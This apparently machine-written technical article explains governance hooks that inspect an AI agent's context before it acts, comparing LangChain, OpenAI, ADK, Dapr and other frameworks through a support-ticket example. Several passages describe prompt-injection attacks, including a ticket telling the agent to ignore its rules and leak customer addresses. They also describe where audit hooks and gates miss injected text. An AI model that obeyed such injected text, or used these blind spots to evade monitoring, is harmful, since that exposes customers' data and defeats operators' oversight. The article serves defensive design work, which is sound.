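# Governance hooks that inspect an AI agent's context before it acts

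## How an agent's context is built, and why anyone would inspect it

A governance hook is code that runs at a fixed point in an AI agent's work, usually just before the agent calls its language model, and reads the text the model is about to receive. Some hooks only record the text, while others can change it or stop the step. Organisations that let agents read customer records or send email have a reason to install hooks, because the model chooses its next action based on the text it receives, and after a few steps most of that text comes from sources that nobody in the organisation has read beforehand.

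An agent here is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next step and acts through tools, such as a database query or a function that sends an email. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the software around it, called the framework (or sometimes the harness), has to send everything the model needs each time. The context is everything the framework sends in one call. It is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

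### One support ticket, step by step

Suppose an online shop has an agent for its support desk, and an employee types "Answer ticket 4182". Before the model receives this request, the framework puts other text in front of it. This text includes the shop developer's standing instructions, which tell the agent to be polite, refund up to €50 and never reveal one customer's data to another. It also includes a description of each tool (one reads a ticket, one looks up an account, one sends a reply). The framework may add notes that the agent saved on an earlier day, which developers call memory, and a few help-centre pages found by a search.

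Real agents work in much the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex builds a request to the model provider from instructions, tool definitions and a list of input items. The list opens with a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. Any standing instructions from the developer and the user come next, followed by the current folder and the user's command shell. Codex then appends what the user typed.

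The model can respond with a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the framework to run something. For ticket 4182, its first response is a request for the ticket. The framework fetches it, appends both the request and the ticket's text to the list, and calls the model again with the whole list. The second response is a request for the customer's account, so the framework looks it up, appends the record, and calls the model again. The third response is a request to send a reply, which the framework carries out. In the fourth call, the model writes a closing line to the employee. A person started only the first of these four model calls.

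Between calls, the framework stores the agent's state, which consists of the conversation, saved notes and settings. The framework builds the context from this state, but the two can differ. For instance, the log may hold the full conversation while the model gets only a summary.

### Who wrote the text

The employee's three words are a small share of the agent's context. The best counts come from coding agents, whose context holds thousands of tokens before the user types anything. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, measured 4,100 tokens of system prompt (the standing instructions) and 8,700 tokens of tool descriptions in version 2.1.309 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For Codex 0.147.0, the figures were 6,100 and 5,300. Users can add more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting outside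 services to agents. Those services supply their own tool descriptions, and Bolin notes that they can change the list of tools during a conversation.

The context grows once the agent starts working. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 761 million model calls that GitHub Copilot's coding agent made in one week of June 2026. The median call carried 68,000 tokens of input. On average, the input was 48% conversation history, 28% messages from tool calls, 14% system prompt, and 10% repository instructions and other context.

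That last figure is hard to interpret because history mixes the user's earlier messages with the model's own earlier output, and Liu and colleagues do not separate them. *TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, uses a smaller dataset of 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex. The average session had 8.9 model calls started by a user's message and 73.6 started by a tool result. When the context grew, it grew by roughly 1,500 to 2,700 tokens per call in both cases, so by these figures about nine-tenths of the growth came at calls started by a tool result. This split is rough, because growth at a call started by the user also includes the model's previous answer, and a message typed during a run is counted under a call started by a tool result. Neither effect looks big enough to bring the user's own words anywhere near a majority of the growth.

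The studies disagree on which component is largest. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that tool results took the largest share in runs of Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other recent systems, whereas in Copilot history took the largest share. Some of the difference may come from how the studies categorize what is in the context. A support agent handling short tickets would also have a smaller context than a coding agent that reads whole files, but the same loop builds both.

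Agents leave much of this material unused. Park and colleagues counted a line of tool output as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, and found that agents used only 27% of the tokens. The frameworks kept the rest in the context until the run ended, so the model received it again with every call.

In the Copilot data, 87% of model calls began without a new message from the user. A filter that checks only what users type would miss all the material that enters the context between user messages.

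### Faults that show up before any action

By the second call for ticket 4182, the context contains text that a stranger wrote. Suppose the ticket complains about a late parcel, then tells the assistant to ignore its rules and put the last ten customers' addresses in the reply. This is prompt injection, which is text written into material the agent reads to make the model follow someone else's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C traces the weakness to the way developers build prompts. They join their own instructions to untrusted content, then treat the model's response as if there were a firm boundary between the two, although current models do not enforce one.

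A team at General Analysis demonstrated a very similar case in 2025, without attacking a real customer. In Willison's (2025) account, a developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets in a database hosted by Supabase. The assistant connects with credentials that bypass the database's row-by-row access rules, and one of the tickets contains instructions addressed to the assistant. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), those instructions direct it to pull private data and write it back into a text field that the attacker can see. The malicious text was in the context before the model proposed any query against the private data.

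The account lookup creates a different problem. The customer's address and order history enter the context at the third call, and the framework sends the whole context to whichever company runs the model. Bolin explains that Codex resends the entire conversation with every request, partly to support OpenAI customers who have opted for Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not store their data. But retention terms only cover data after it arrives, so the record still leaves the shop at that call and every later one, even if the reply never mentions it. Whether that counts as a leak depends on what the shop has agreed with its customers and its provider, since it may well be allowed to share an address but not a card number.

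Another problem is that the shop's own instructions can drop out of the context. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, many frameworks compact it by replacing most of it with a summary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only appears later. Losing an early constraint can also trigger an inconsistent action whose effects carry through the rest of the run, according to He and colleagues. If the employee began by typing "no refund on this one" and the summary omits it, the model can't tell that anyone said so.

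Compaction happens in fairly few sessions, but it is much more common in long ones. Zhu and colleagues found it in 9.7% of sessions, and 86.5% of the compactions came in the middle of a run rather than right after the user typed something. In the Copilot traces, only 7.8% of sessions included a compaction, but those sessions used 44% of all tokens.

Old instructions can also remain in the context after they have been replaced. When a user changes the approval settings during a conversation, Codex appends a message with the new permissions and leaves the earlier message in place, because providers can reuse earlier computation only if the start of the prompt stays identical. Some clutter is accidental. *Fight context rot with context observability*, from nilenso, describes a viewer that breaks a context into its components. Its developer tried it on one of the company's own agents and found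 that a typo had included the same specification under two names. The duplicate took up about 13% of the context.

A check can find an injected sentence or a card number by scanning the text. Detecting a missing instruction is harder because the check also needs a specification of what the context should contain.

### Hooks, gates and gateways

A hook is a point in the agent's loop where the framework runs code supplied from outside. Hooks are also called callbacks, middleware, interceptors or filters in documentation. As of March 2026, *Agent Callbacks*, a documentation page for Mozilla.ai's any-agent library, listed four hooks: before and after each model call and each tool execution. Other frameworks expose different ones.

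Hooks differ in what they are allowed to do at that point. An observer can read and record but cannot alter or stop anything. On the support desk, it might log that the third call contained an account record. A gate decides whether the step goes ahead, so it could refuse the second call because the ticket appears to contain an injection. A rewriting hook can change the context before the model receives it, for example by replacing the card number with a placeholder.

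A callback that edits only the trace, the record of a model call, is easy to mistake for one that changes what the model receives. The any-agent page includes a callback that runs just before the model call, moves the input messages to a separate file and leaves a reference in their place. In the page's pseudocode, this changes only the trace, because the framework calls the model with a separate variable that holds the conversation. If the conversation included a card number, the callback would remove it from the trace, but the provider would still receive it.

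Hooks that can stop an agent grew out of hooks that only observed it. A callback is a function that a developer gives to other software to run at a set moment, and agent frameworks first used callbacks mostly for logging. Even in October 2025, nilenso's developer complained that most monitoring tools reported cost, delays and errors but treated the context as a single block. The any-agent page shows that a callback needs little change to go from logging to stopping an agent. One example callback counts web searches, and another, written to the same interface, ends the run by raising an error once the count passes a maximum. Later in 2026, Park and colleagues presented Agency, a layer that fits over existing agents such as Claude Code and can edit their context. They aimed to cut costs and report savings of up to 35%, but a safety check could use the same kind of access.

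Someone responsible for the agent's conduct sets the rules, and the governance layer consists of those rules and the software that applies them through hooks. At the shop, the security team might decide that no card number may go to the model provider. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that other controls leave a gap. Written instructions make a bad action less likely but cannot block it. Access permissions can block actions, but usually without regard to what the agent has already read. They are also sceptical of checks that run inside the agent's own process, because an agent that can write code could in principle bypass them. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. If they are right, many hooks would have this weakness, because the framework runs them in the same process as the agent.

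A gateway partly addresses that worry. It is a proxy outside the agent's process that receives model calls or tool calls, checks them and passes them on. Codex lets its user set the address it sends model requests to, so a company could send them to its own server and inspect each context there.

### Checking the input and checking the proposal

A hook before the model call examines the model's input, and a hook before the tool runs examines what the model then proposes to do. In ticket 4182, the input hook can catch the injected sentence as soon as the ticket arrives, and only it can keep the card number from the provider. But it has to act without knowing what the model would have done. A customer might paste a scam email into a ticket to ask whether it is genuine, and a hook that refuses anything resembling an injection would turn that customer away.

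The check on the proposal examines a specific recipient and the text of a reply. It could stop ten addresses from going out, whether the cause was an injection, a lost instruction or an ordinary mistake by the model. But it runs too late to protect anything the provider has already received, and the action alone may not reveal the problem. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads from a database and then sends an external email. Each step can be routine, but together they may be data theft, so a rule against it has to depend on both what the agent has read and what it is about to send.

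## Where in the loop a hook can read the context

A hook can inspect text only if the text has arrived when the hook runs and the framework passes it to the hook. On ticket 4182, a hook that runs when the employee presses enter misses the injected sentence, which arrives later. Another hook might run before each of the four model calls but never receive the shop's standing instructions, because the framework keeps them somewhere else.

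LangChain, an open-source framework for building agents, has hooks at several points in the loop. A developer gives the agent a list of components called middleware, each containing one or more hooks. LangChain's *Custom middleware* sorts the hooks into two styles. Node-style hooks run between steps. `before_agent` runs once at the start of a run and `before_model` runs before each model call, while the matching `after_` hooks run at the end of the run and after each model call. Wrap-style hooks enclose a call. For instance, `wrap_model_call` receives the request and a function called the handler, and the model call happens when the hook runs the handler. LangChain does not date its documentation, but its *Guardrails* page mentions a feature that needs version 1.3.2 of the Python package, and its JavaScript guide, which gives the same order of execution, mentions one that needs version 1.4.3.

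### Once per run

`before_agent` runs each time the application starts the agent. It receives the state, which includes the stored messages, and the runtime, which holds settings such as the user's ID and gives access to long-term memory. When the employee types "Answer ticket 4182", the hook receives that message and any earlier conversation the application saved. Four model calls follow, but the hook doesn't run again, so it never receives the ticket or the account record.

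LangChain recommends this position for authentication, rate limits and requests that the agent should refuse outright. One early check suits these because they depend on who is asking and what they ask for. LangChain's sample filter takes the first message in the state, confirms that it is a user message, and searches it for the words "hack", "exploit" and "malware". In a saved conversation, the first message is the oldest one, so if the employee comes back with a second request, the sample code would search the first request again and ignore the new one. A developer can fix this by reading the latest message instead, but the hook would still cover only what people type.

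### Before each model call, from the stored state

`before_model` receives the same two objects as `before_agent`, but it runs before every model call. The state contains the ticket's text by the second call and the customer's account record by the third, so this is the earliest LangChain position described so far where a hook could catch the injected sentence before the model reads it.

The hook still doesn't receive the whole context. LangChain keeps the system message and tool descriptions outside the stored messages and adds them when it builds the request, so a hook that reads only the state receives neither. They can run to thousands of tokens, as they do in Claude Code. If an outside service connected over MCP put an injection into one of its tool descriptions, a `before_model` hook couldn't find it in the state.

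Summaries cause a different problem. LangChain's *Context engineering in agents* explains that the built-in component for condensing long conversations permanently replaces the older messages in the state. The sample configuration starts summarising at 4,000 tokens and keeps the latest 20 messages. If the summary drops the employee's "no refund on this one", the model and the hook would both work from a conversation that lacks the instruction, and comparing the context with the state would not reveal the omission. The hook would need its own copy of the instruction from before the summary. LangChain middleware can add its own fields to the state, so a component could save the restriction early and look for it at each later call.

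Even when the state contains the dangerous text, the check may not read it. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* describes a component that connects the company's NeMo Guardrails toolkit to LangChain. The component checks the input in `before_model`, which runs before every model call. But the input checks skip tool results, which NVIDIA lists as a limitation. The ticket reaches the agent as a tool result, so the injected sentence would be in the state at the second, third and fourth checks, but none of them would examine it.

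LangChain's component for finding personal data has a similar default. It checks user messages before the model call, but it checks tool results only if the developer sets `apply_to_tool_results` to true. At the shop, a card number in the account record would reach the model provider unless the developer had changed that setting. NVIDIA suggests checking the model's final response as a partial remedy. This may keep the number out of the reply to the customer, but the provider will already have received it.

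### Around the model call, with the assembled request

A `wrap_model_call` hook can read much more. It receives a `ModelRequest` object. Supermodel Tools' *ModelRequest Class*, a third-party copy of LangChain's source code from early 2026, shows that the object's fields include the messages, the system message, the tools, the required response format, the model and its settings, the state, and the runtime. The hook can check whether the €50 refund limit is still in the system message, and it can read every tool description in the request at that point.

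The model field matters for the shop's rule about customer data. In LangChain's sample code, a component uses a Claude model for conversations above 20 messages and one of two OpenAI models for shorter ones, so the length of the conversation determines which company receives the account record. If the shop has a data agreement with only one of these companies, a hook has to read the request after the component chooses the model to apply the rule.

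A hook in this position can still read the wrong field. The request contains one list of messages in `request.messages` and another inside the state, and a comment in LangChain's sample code describes the first as a shortcut for the second. The two lists match until some middleware uses the request's `override` method to replace the messages for one call, which leaves the stored ones unchanged. LangChain calls this a transient update, and a hook that reads the state would miss it.

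CopilotKit's *Guardrails & DLP* also warns that a check moved into a wrap-style hook needs a second, asynchronous version, because the agents CopilotKit connects to web applications run asynchronously. A hook with only a synchronous version raises an error in those agents, whereas `before_model` works either way.

### An auditor that misses a document

When several components have hooks, LangChain first runs all the `before_model` hooks in the order the components are listed. The `wrap_model_call` hooks then nest like function calls. The first component's hook receives the request and passes it to the second component's hook, and so on until the last hook calls the model. The `after_model` hooks then run in reverse order, from the last component to the first.

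Suppose the shop installs an auditor to log what the model receives and a memory component to look up documents that might help with the ticket. The developer lists the auditor first. The auditor does its logging in `before_model`, and the memory component adds its document inside `wrap_model_call`. This is realistic, since LangChain's own examples use `wrap_model_call` to add descriptions of uploaded files and samples of a user's writing style.

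At the second model call, the state contains three messages: the employee's request, the model's request for the ticket, and the ticket's text.

1. The auditor's `before_model` hook runs and logs three messages.
2. LangChain builds the request from the state and passes it to the memory component.
3. The memory component finds last year's refund policy, which allowed refunds of up to €100, and adds it as a fourth message.
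4. The model receives four messages.

The log therefore omits the policy, and it will still be missing at the next call, because the memory component changed only the request and LangChain never saved the addition. If the model then promises a €90 refund, someone reading the log would see that the refund exceeds the €50 limit but find no explanation.

To log the altered request, the developer has to move the logging to `wrap_model_call` and also swap the two components, so that the auditor comes after the memory component. Swapping them alone doesn't help, because every `before_model` hook finishes before any `wrap_model_call` hook starts, whatever the order of the list. Moving the logging alone doesn't help either, because the auditor is then the outermost layer and receives the request before the memory component has changed it. The auditor runs again after the handler returns, but it gets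 back only the model's response, not the altered request.

| Where the auditor logs | Order of the list | Messages logged | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `before_model` | auditor, memory | 3 | 4 |
| `before_model` | memory, auditor | 3 | 4 |
| `wrap_model_call` | auditor, memory | 3 | 4 |
| `wrap_model_call` | memory, auditor | 4 | 4 |

The last arrangement works only if the auditor reads `request.messages`. If it reads the messages in the state, it logs three again.

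The results differ if the memory component writes the document into the state from its own `before_model` hook. An auditor that logs in `before_model` and comes first in the list would miss the document at this call but find it at the next, because the state would contain it by then. An auditor that logs in `wrap_model_call` would find the document at this call, whatever the auditor's position in the list. So the innermost `wrap_model_call` hook finds the document with either kind of memory component.

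An auditor in the innermost position also counts requests more accurately. A wrapping hook can run its handler once, several times or not at all. LangChain's sample retry component, for example, makes up to three attempts when a call fails. If the auditor is outside that component and the first two attempts fail, the log has one entry although the framework tried to send the context three times. If a cache sits between the auditor and the model and returns a stored answer, the auditor logs a request that was never sent. An innermost auditor would log three entries in the first case and none in the second.

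Reading the context too early can also cause false alarms. In one of LangChain's examples, `wrap_model_call` adds compliance rules, such as getting consent before processing personal data. A `before_model` hook that checks for those rules would report them missing at every call, even though the model receives them each time.

LangChain's list of best practices advises developers to "place critical middleware first in the list". This advice suits a gate better than an audit log. A developer who considers an audit log critical and puts it first could end up with the incomplete log from the example. A gate placed first can end the run before other components do any work, including work that may send data elsewhere. LangChain's summariser, for example, makes a separate model call, so if it ran before the check for card numbers, it could send a card number to a model. The outermost wrapping hook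 also controls whether anything inside it runs.

But a gate at the front of the list can't check the retrieved policy. A team that wants both an early gate and a check on the policy would need two separate entries, one at the front and one at the end, because a single component can contain several hooks but has only one place in the order. This arrangement fails if someone later adds another component after the final check.

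### At a gateway outside the process

A gateway receives the request after all of these hooks have finished, so it can read the refund policy, the system message and the tool descriptions regardless of the order of the LangChain middleware. One gateway can cover all of the shop's agents, even if they are built with different frameworks. It still can't read text that the provider adds on its own side.

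The gateway has no record of how the request was assembled. LangChain's examples add file descriptions, writing samples and compliance rules as messages with the role "user". If the memory component follows the same pattern, the refund policy reaches the gateway looking like something the employee typed. The innermost `wrap_model_call` hook receives the same label, but it also has the state, so it can compare the request's messages with the stored conversation and find that the policy is only in the request. A gateway could do this only if the application also sent it the state.

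NeuralTrust, a security vendor, recommends middleware when a company owns the agent's code and a gateway when it wants coverage without changing the application. It also says a gateway cannot see individual tool calls, which seems too strong if it means the text of the calls. The model's response contains its request for a tool, and the next model call usually contains the result, so a gateway that reads whole requests and responses could read both. But it can't observe the framework running the tool in between, and a tool may have sent an email by the time its result reaches the gateway. To inspect that step, a company would need a hook at the tool call or a separate proxy for tools.

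Some checks run on an outside server without being gateways. In Grafana's *Set up guards*, the application's own code contacts Grafana's service before each model call and gets back a decision to allow or deny it. If that code runs before the memory component, the service never receives the policy. So a buyer who hears that a check runs "outside the agent" still needs to know when the agent sends it the context.

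### How other frameworks divide the positions

The input guardrail, the best-known hook in OpenAI's agent-building library, the OpenAI Agents SDK, covers only the start of a run. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, it receives the same input as the agent and by default runs alongside the model rather than before it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, an undated guide that links to Codex 0.167.0, adds that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, so they don't run again when that agent hands the conversation to another.

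Suppose the shop has a reception agent that passes refund tickets to a refunds agent. The developer attaches a strict input guardrail to the refunds agent, the one that can spend money. The guardrail doesn't run when a ticket comes through reception, because it runs only if the conversation starts with the refunds agent. OpenAI attaches guardrails to individual agents because different agents often need different ones, so a developer could easily expect each agent's guardrail to run when that agent takes over. For workflows with several agents, OpenAI advises placing checks next to the tools that have side effects.

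The same SDK has a separate hook that is much closer to LangChain's `wrap_model_call`. OpenAI's *RunConfig* describes a filter that runs just before the model call and receives the system instructions and input items. A developer sets it for the whole run rather than for one agent. *Run Config*, an unofficial copy of the Python reference, lists only those two fields in the data for the model, with no separate field for tool descriptions, although the filter also receives the agent object.

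*Tool output trimmer*, from the same unofficial copy, describes a filter that comes with the SDK, runs before each model call, and shortens large tool results from earlier in the conversation. A filter in this position can therefore read tool results, which an input guardrail on "Answer ticket 4182" would never receive. The run configuration has one slot for such a filter, so if the shop wants to trim old results and also log the context, its developer has to do both in one function. The logging has to come after the trimming, or the log would contain text that the model didn't get.

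A developer who also needs the tool descriptions can wrap the SDK's model call. Redis, a database company, documents middleware that does this. Its request object includes the tools, the output format and the possible handoffs to other agents. It also has fields for the ID of a previous response or a stored conversation, and such an ID may replace text that the provider holds.

Pydantic AI, a Python framework, follows LangChain's ordering closely. According to a March 2026 copy of Pydantic's *Hooks*, the hooks that come before a step run in the order the developer registered them, and the first wrapping hook is the outermost. Pydantic AI's `before_model_request` runs before each model call and receives the messages, model settings and request parameters, whereas LangChain's `before_model` receives the state. Another hook, `prepare_tools`, handles the tool definitions the model receives at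 each step. An auditor registered before the memory component can still miss the refund policy.

Pydantic AI also has hooks around each step of the agent's internal graph, including the step that calls the model. A wrapping hook runs when the developer starts the agent in the usual ways, but not when the developer's code loops over the steps itself. A check placed in one could therefore run in production but not in a colleague's script that runs the same agent, or vice versa.

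Strands Agents, another open-source framework, passes its hooks the most explicit version of the model request. In the TypeScript version, *InvokeModelContext* lists the messages, system prompt, tool specifications, tool choice and model. The hook can also read an estimate of the input's length in tokens and how many blocks at the end of the last user message Strands rebuilds on every call. This count helps an auditor because text that changes with each call is easy to miss in a stored conversation.

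But a developer who copied the sample guardrail from Strands Agents would get a much narrower check of the input. The Python sample has one check for user input and another that reads the assistant's last message afterwards. The input check runs when the framework adds a message to the conversation. It ignores any message without the role "user" and joins only the text blocks for the detector to read. Neither check reads the system prompt or the tool specifications.

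Cloudflare's agent framework Think separates how often a hook runs from how much it receives. Cloudflare's *Lifecycle hooks*, last updated on 24 August 2026, describes a hook called `beforeTurn` that receives the full assembled context: the system prompt, the messages after any trimming, the model, and the combined tools from every source, including MCP. This is far more than LangChain's `before_agent` gets. But it runs once per turn, and a turn can contain many model calls. On ticket 4182, `beforeTurn` could read every tool description and would still run too early for the ticket, assuming that the tools run on the server within one turn. (It does run again when Think automatically continues a turn after a tool result.)

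Think runs `beforeStep` before each of the calls in between. The hook receives the context that the underlying AI SDK library prepares for the step, including the step number and the results of previous steps. It can also change settings for that step, so the model may receive a different request from the one `beforeTurn` inspected. A check for injected text in tool results therefore belongs in `beforeStep`, while `beforeTurn` is enough for a rule about which tools the agent has when the turn begins.

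| Position | Content the hook receives | Does it run before every model call? |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain `before_agent` | State and runtime at the start of the run | No, once per run |
| LangChain `before_model` | State and runtime, without the system message or tool descriptions | Yes |
| LangChain `wrap_model_call` | Messages, system message, tools, model and settings, plus the state; inner hooks can still change the request | Yes, unless an outer hook skips the call |
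| OpenAI input guardrail | The input to the first agent | No, once at the start |
| OpenAI model-input filter | System instructions and input items, plus the agent object | Yes |
| Pydantic AI `before_model_request` | Messages, model settings and request parameters | Yes |
| Strands model middleware | Messages, system prompt, tool specifications, tool choice and model | Yes |
| Strands sample guardrail (input check) | Text blocks of a new user message | No, when the framework adds a message |
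| Cloudflare `beforeTurn` | System prompt, messages, tools and model | No, once per turn |
| Cloudflare `beforeStep` | The AI SDK's context for the step, including earlier results | Yes |
| Gateway for model calls | The request as the application sends it | Yes, for calls that go through it |

Hooks at the tool call vary just as much in what they can read of the conversation. In an example from Datadog, the function that carries out a tool call receives the name of the tool group, the path and the arguments, but none of the conversation. It could check that a reply is going to one customer, but not whether the ticket contained an instruction to include ten other people's addresses. Cloudflare's `beforeToolCall` receives the tool's name and input and the messages available then, so a hook could compare the reply with the ticket that led to it.

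## What a hook may do, and which rules that lets it enforce

After a hook reads the context, it returns one of a fixed set of values, defined by the framework, that determines what the framework does next. On ticket 4182, that set determines whether the shop can remove an account number and continue, or can only stop. The set also limits which rules a hook can enforce. Computer scientists had worked out such limits in some detail about twenty years before the first agents built on language models.

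### Five possible answers

Dapr's undated page *Hooks and Human-in-the-Loop* lists five answers a hook can give in Dapr Agents, an open-source framework that can resume an agent's work after a crash. `Proceed` lets the step run as planned, and `Mutate` rewrites its inputs. `Skip` cancels the step and uses the hook's own result instead. `Deny` blocks the step and gives a reason. `RequireApproval` pauses the agent until a person responds.

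Suppose the account record for ticket 4182 includes the customer's bank account number, and the shop has a hook in `before_llm_call`, which runs before every model call. At the third call, the hook could return `Mutate` to replace the number with a placeholder. It could return `Deny`, and Dapr would substitute a message for the model's reply saying that the call was blocked. Or it could return `Skip` with its own message, such as "A colleague will answer this ticket."

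The model hook couldn't ask the employee for approval, because Dapr accepts `RequireApproval` only before tool calls. After a crash, Dapr reruns the agent's workflow code and fills in the recorded results of finished steps. This works only if the code, including the part that waits for a person, makes the same decisions the second time. Tool hooks run in that workflow code, but model hooks run inside a recorded step so that they can do unpredictable things like searching the web. Dapr's developers gave up approvals in model hooks to allow this. The shop could get much the same protection by asking for approval before the account lookup, which is a tool call, while the number is still outside the context.

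Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) gives a hook fewer options. According to ADK's *Types of Callbacks*, an undated page whose Go samples use version 2 of the kit, a `before_model_callback` can return nothing, and the model call goes ahead. If it returns a response object, ADK skips the call and uses the object as if the model had produced it. The rest of the program therefore receives a refusal and a cached answer in the same form. The substitute text in ADK's sample includes a notice that the callback blocked the call. Without such a notice, someone reading the conversation could mistake the callback's refusal for the model's.

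You can't tell what a hook can do from its name alone. Version 0.3.1 of agnt-core, a Rust library for building agents, has an interface called `Observer`. Its documentation page, *Observer*, lists five methods that only receive notifications, for example when a step begins or a tool finishes. A sixth method, `should_dispatch`, runs before every tool call and can return `Refused`. The agent then skips the tool and gives the model the hook's message in place of the tool's result. By default the method allows every call, so a team that installs someone else's `Observer` for logging has to read its code to find out whether it can also block tool calls.

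| Answer | ADK `before_model_callback` | Dapr `before_llm_call` | agnt-core `should_dispatch` (tool calls only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Return `None` | `Proceed()` or `None` | `Allow` |
| Rewrite | Change the request, then return `None` | `Mutate(payload=...)` | No |
| Refuse | Return a response containing a refusal | `Deny(reason=...)` | `Refused` with a message |
| Substitute a result | Return a response | `Skip(result=...)` | Only the refusal message |
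| Ask a person | No separate answer | No, only before tool calls | The method can wait for a person before it returns |

A refusal usually leaves the agent running. In agnt-core, the model may then call a different tool or try the same tool with other arguments. If a gate refuses an email that contains ten customers' addresses, the agent might next try to put the addresses in a comment on the ticket, so the gate has to cover that tool as well. Refusing a model call also leaves the stored conversation unchanged, so the next call would again include the injected sentence in ticket 4182 unless other code had removed it.

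Hooks at the same point can interfere with each other. Dapr runs them in the order they were registered and stops at the first result other than `Proceed`. Suppose the shop registers a hook that masks account numbers, followed by a gate that checks for injections. If a ticket contains only an injection, the gate blocks it. But if the context also contains an account number, the first hook returns `Mutate`, Dapr skips the gate, and the model receives the injection. Testing each problem separately would miss this. The shop could register the gate first, since the gate returns `Proceed` when it finds no injection, and the masking hook then runs.

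ADK also stops at the first result. Its documentation shows a list with a policy check followed by a logger. When the policy check refuses a call, ADK doesn't run the logger, so the refusal isn't logged.

### Copies and shared objects

ADK gives the callback the request object it is about to send to the model. The Python sample adds a prefix to the system instruction in that object and returns `None`. The model receives the changed instruction, even though a callback that changes nothing also returns `None`.

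Dapr gives the hook a copy and ignores any changes to it. To alter the step, the hook must return `Mutate` with the new content. Before a model call, Dapr merges this content into the request field by field. A hook that returns only `messages` leaves the tool descriptions unchanged, but it must return the complete list of messages because its list replaces the old one.

Each design makes a different mistake easy. Suppose a developer writes a logging hook that masks account numbers in messages before saving them. If the hook and the agent share the message object, the model also sees the masked numbers, and the agent might tell a customer that the refund went to "[masked]". Giving the hook a copy avoids this because only the log changes. But suppose another developer moves a masking function from ADK to Dapr, and it still edits the messages in place and returns `None`. Dapr discards the edit,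 and the account number goes to the provider. This second mistake is probably worse for the shop, and the hook's own output wouldn't reveal it, so a test has to examine the request that leaves the application.

ADK's samples show how hard this is to follow. The TypeScript version copies the configuration to avoid changing the agent's original settings, edits the copy, and puts it in the request. The Java version builds a new request with the edited instruction but stores it only in a local variable. It prints the modified instruction, then prints that the call is going ahead with the original request. The same example changes what the model receives in Python and TypeScript, but not in Java.

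The hook's return value is more explicit in ADK's Kotlin version. According to ADK's *beforeModel*, the hook returns either `Continue`, which carries the request to send, or `Break`, which carries a response to use in place of the model's. A reviewer can then look for rewrites in the return value, but could miss changes the hook makes directly to the original object, if that object allows edits.

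An auditor wants a hook that provably cannot alter the context. If the agent promises a €90 refund and the log is the main evidence, an investigator needs to know that the logger didn't cause the promise by removing the €50 limit from the context. The shop would also like to update its logging package without retesting the agent's behaviour. The notification methods in agnt-core nearly guarantee that they cannot alter the context. They receive read-only references and return nothing, and Rust's compiler rejects ordinary code that tries to change data through such a reference. Rust has ways around this, but a reviewer can search for them.

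Any Dapr hook that runs before the model call may return `Mutate` or `Deny`, so Dapr has no slot there limited to observers. A developer could come close to this restriction with a wrapper that calls the logging function on a copy of the context, discards its result, and always returns `Proceed`. A reviewer would then have to check a few lines of wrapper rather than the whole logging package. Copying takes little time compared with a model call, since a coding agent's context is typically only a few hundred kilobytes of text.

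Giving a hook a copy of the agent's context mainly protects the original from accidental changes. Hostile code in the same Python process could still search memory for the original, and a logging function that never returns would stall the agent without changing the context.

### Hooks that add rules to the prompt

Some hooks rewrite the context by adding instructions. Bandara, Gore and colleagues tried this in *Think Before You Act* (2026) with agents that run a supermarket chain's supply chain. Before each model call, their middleware fetches the rules for that agent and puts them at the front of the system prompt. It also tells the model to check every planned action against the rules and write down whether to proceed, correct itself or escalate to a person. One rule requires a person's approval for any order above $10,000.

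In the test, the model faced four scenarios ten times each, with varied wording, and decided correctly in 38 of 40 runs. In both errors, the middleware had supplied the right rules and the model had identified the conflict in its written reasoning. One error involved a $45,000 order. A gate on the ordering tool could compare that amount with the limit in one line of code, and the wording of the request wouldn't affect the result.

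Bandara and colleagues also report perfect precision for escalation, meaning that all 19 runs that escalated should have. However, 20 runs should have escalated, and the one that didn't involved a $45,000 order.

Bandara and colleagues argue for putting rules in the prompt because a model can apply a rule's purpose to situations its author didn't foresee, whereas a fixed check covers only the cases its author wrote down. That seems right for a rule like "don't mislead the customer", which nobody can reduce to comparing two numbers. But their experiment doesn't compare the two approaches. Their example of this flexibility is an agent that declines to contact an unregistered supplier, and a lookup in the supplier register would also have prevented that contact. They themselves recommend a deterministic enforcement layer for applications that need certainty, and list prompt injection as an open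 weakness.

A hook that adds a rule can guarantee only that the rule's text is in the context at every call. The model may still break the rule, because its response also depends on everything else in the context, including the customer's ticket. Code checks the proposed action against the rule only if the shop adds a second hook at the tool call.

The same limit applies to warnings about untrusted text. In one of Dapr's samples, a hook searches the web for the user's question and adds the results to the prompt. It puts them between markers and tells the model not to follow any instructions inside. This may make an injection less likely to succeed, but any hostile text the hook added still reaches the model.

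### What a trustworthy check needs

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Many of these users could write their own programs, and a hostile one might alter the operating system to get around its security controls. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a defence that is now known as a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use protected data. It has to meet three requirements:

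1. The system always invokes it, so there is no other route to the data.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

A hook can fail any of these. LangChain's `before_agent` runs only once per run, so it fails the first when used to check tool results. A hook in the same process as an agent that writes and runs code may fail the second. Whether a hook meets the third depends on how it decides. People can verify a function that compares an order with a limit, but nobody can exhaustively test a hook that uses another language model to flag suspicious tickets, even if the hook's own code is short, because the model makes the decision.

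### What a gate can enforce by stopping a run

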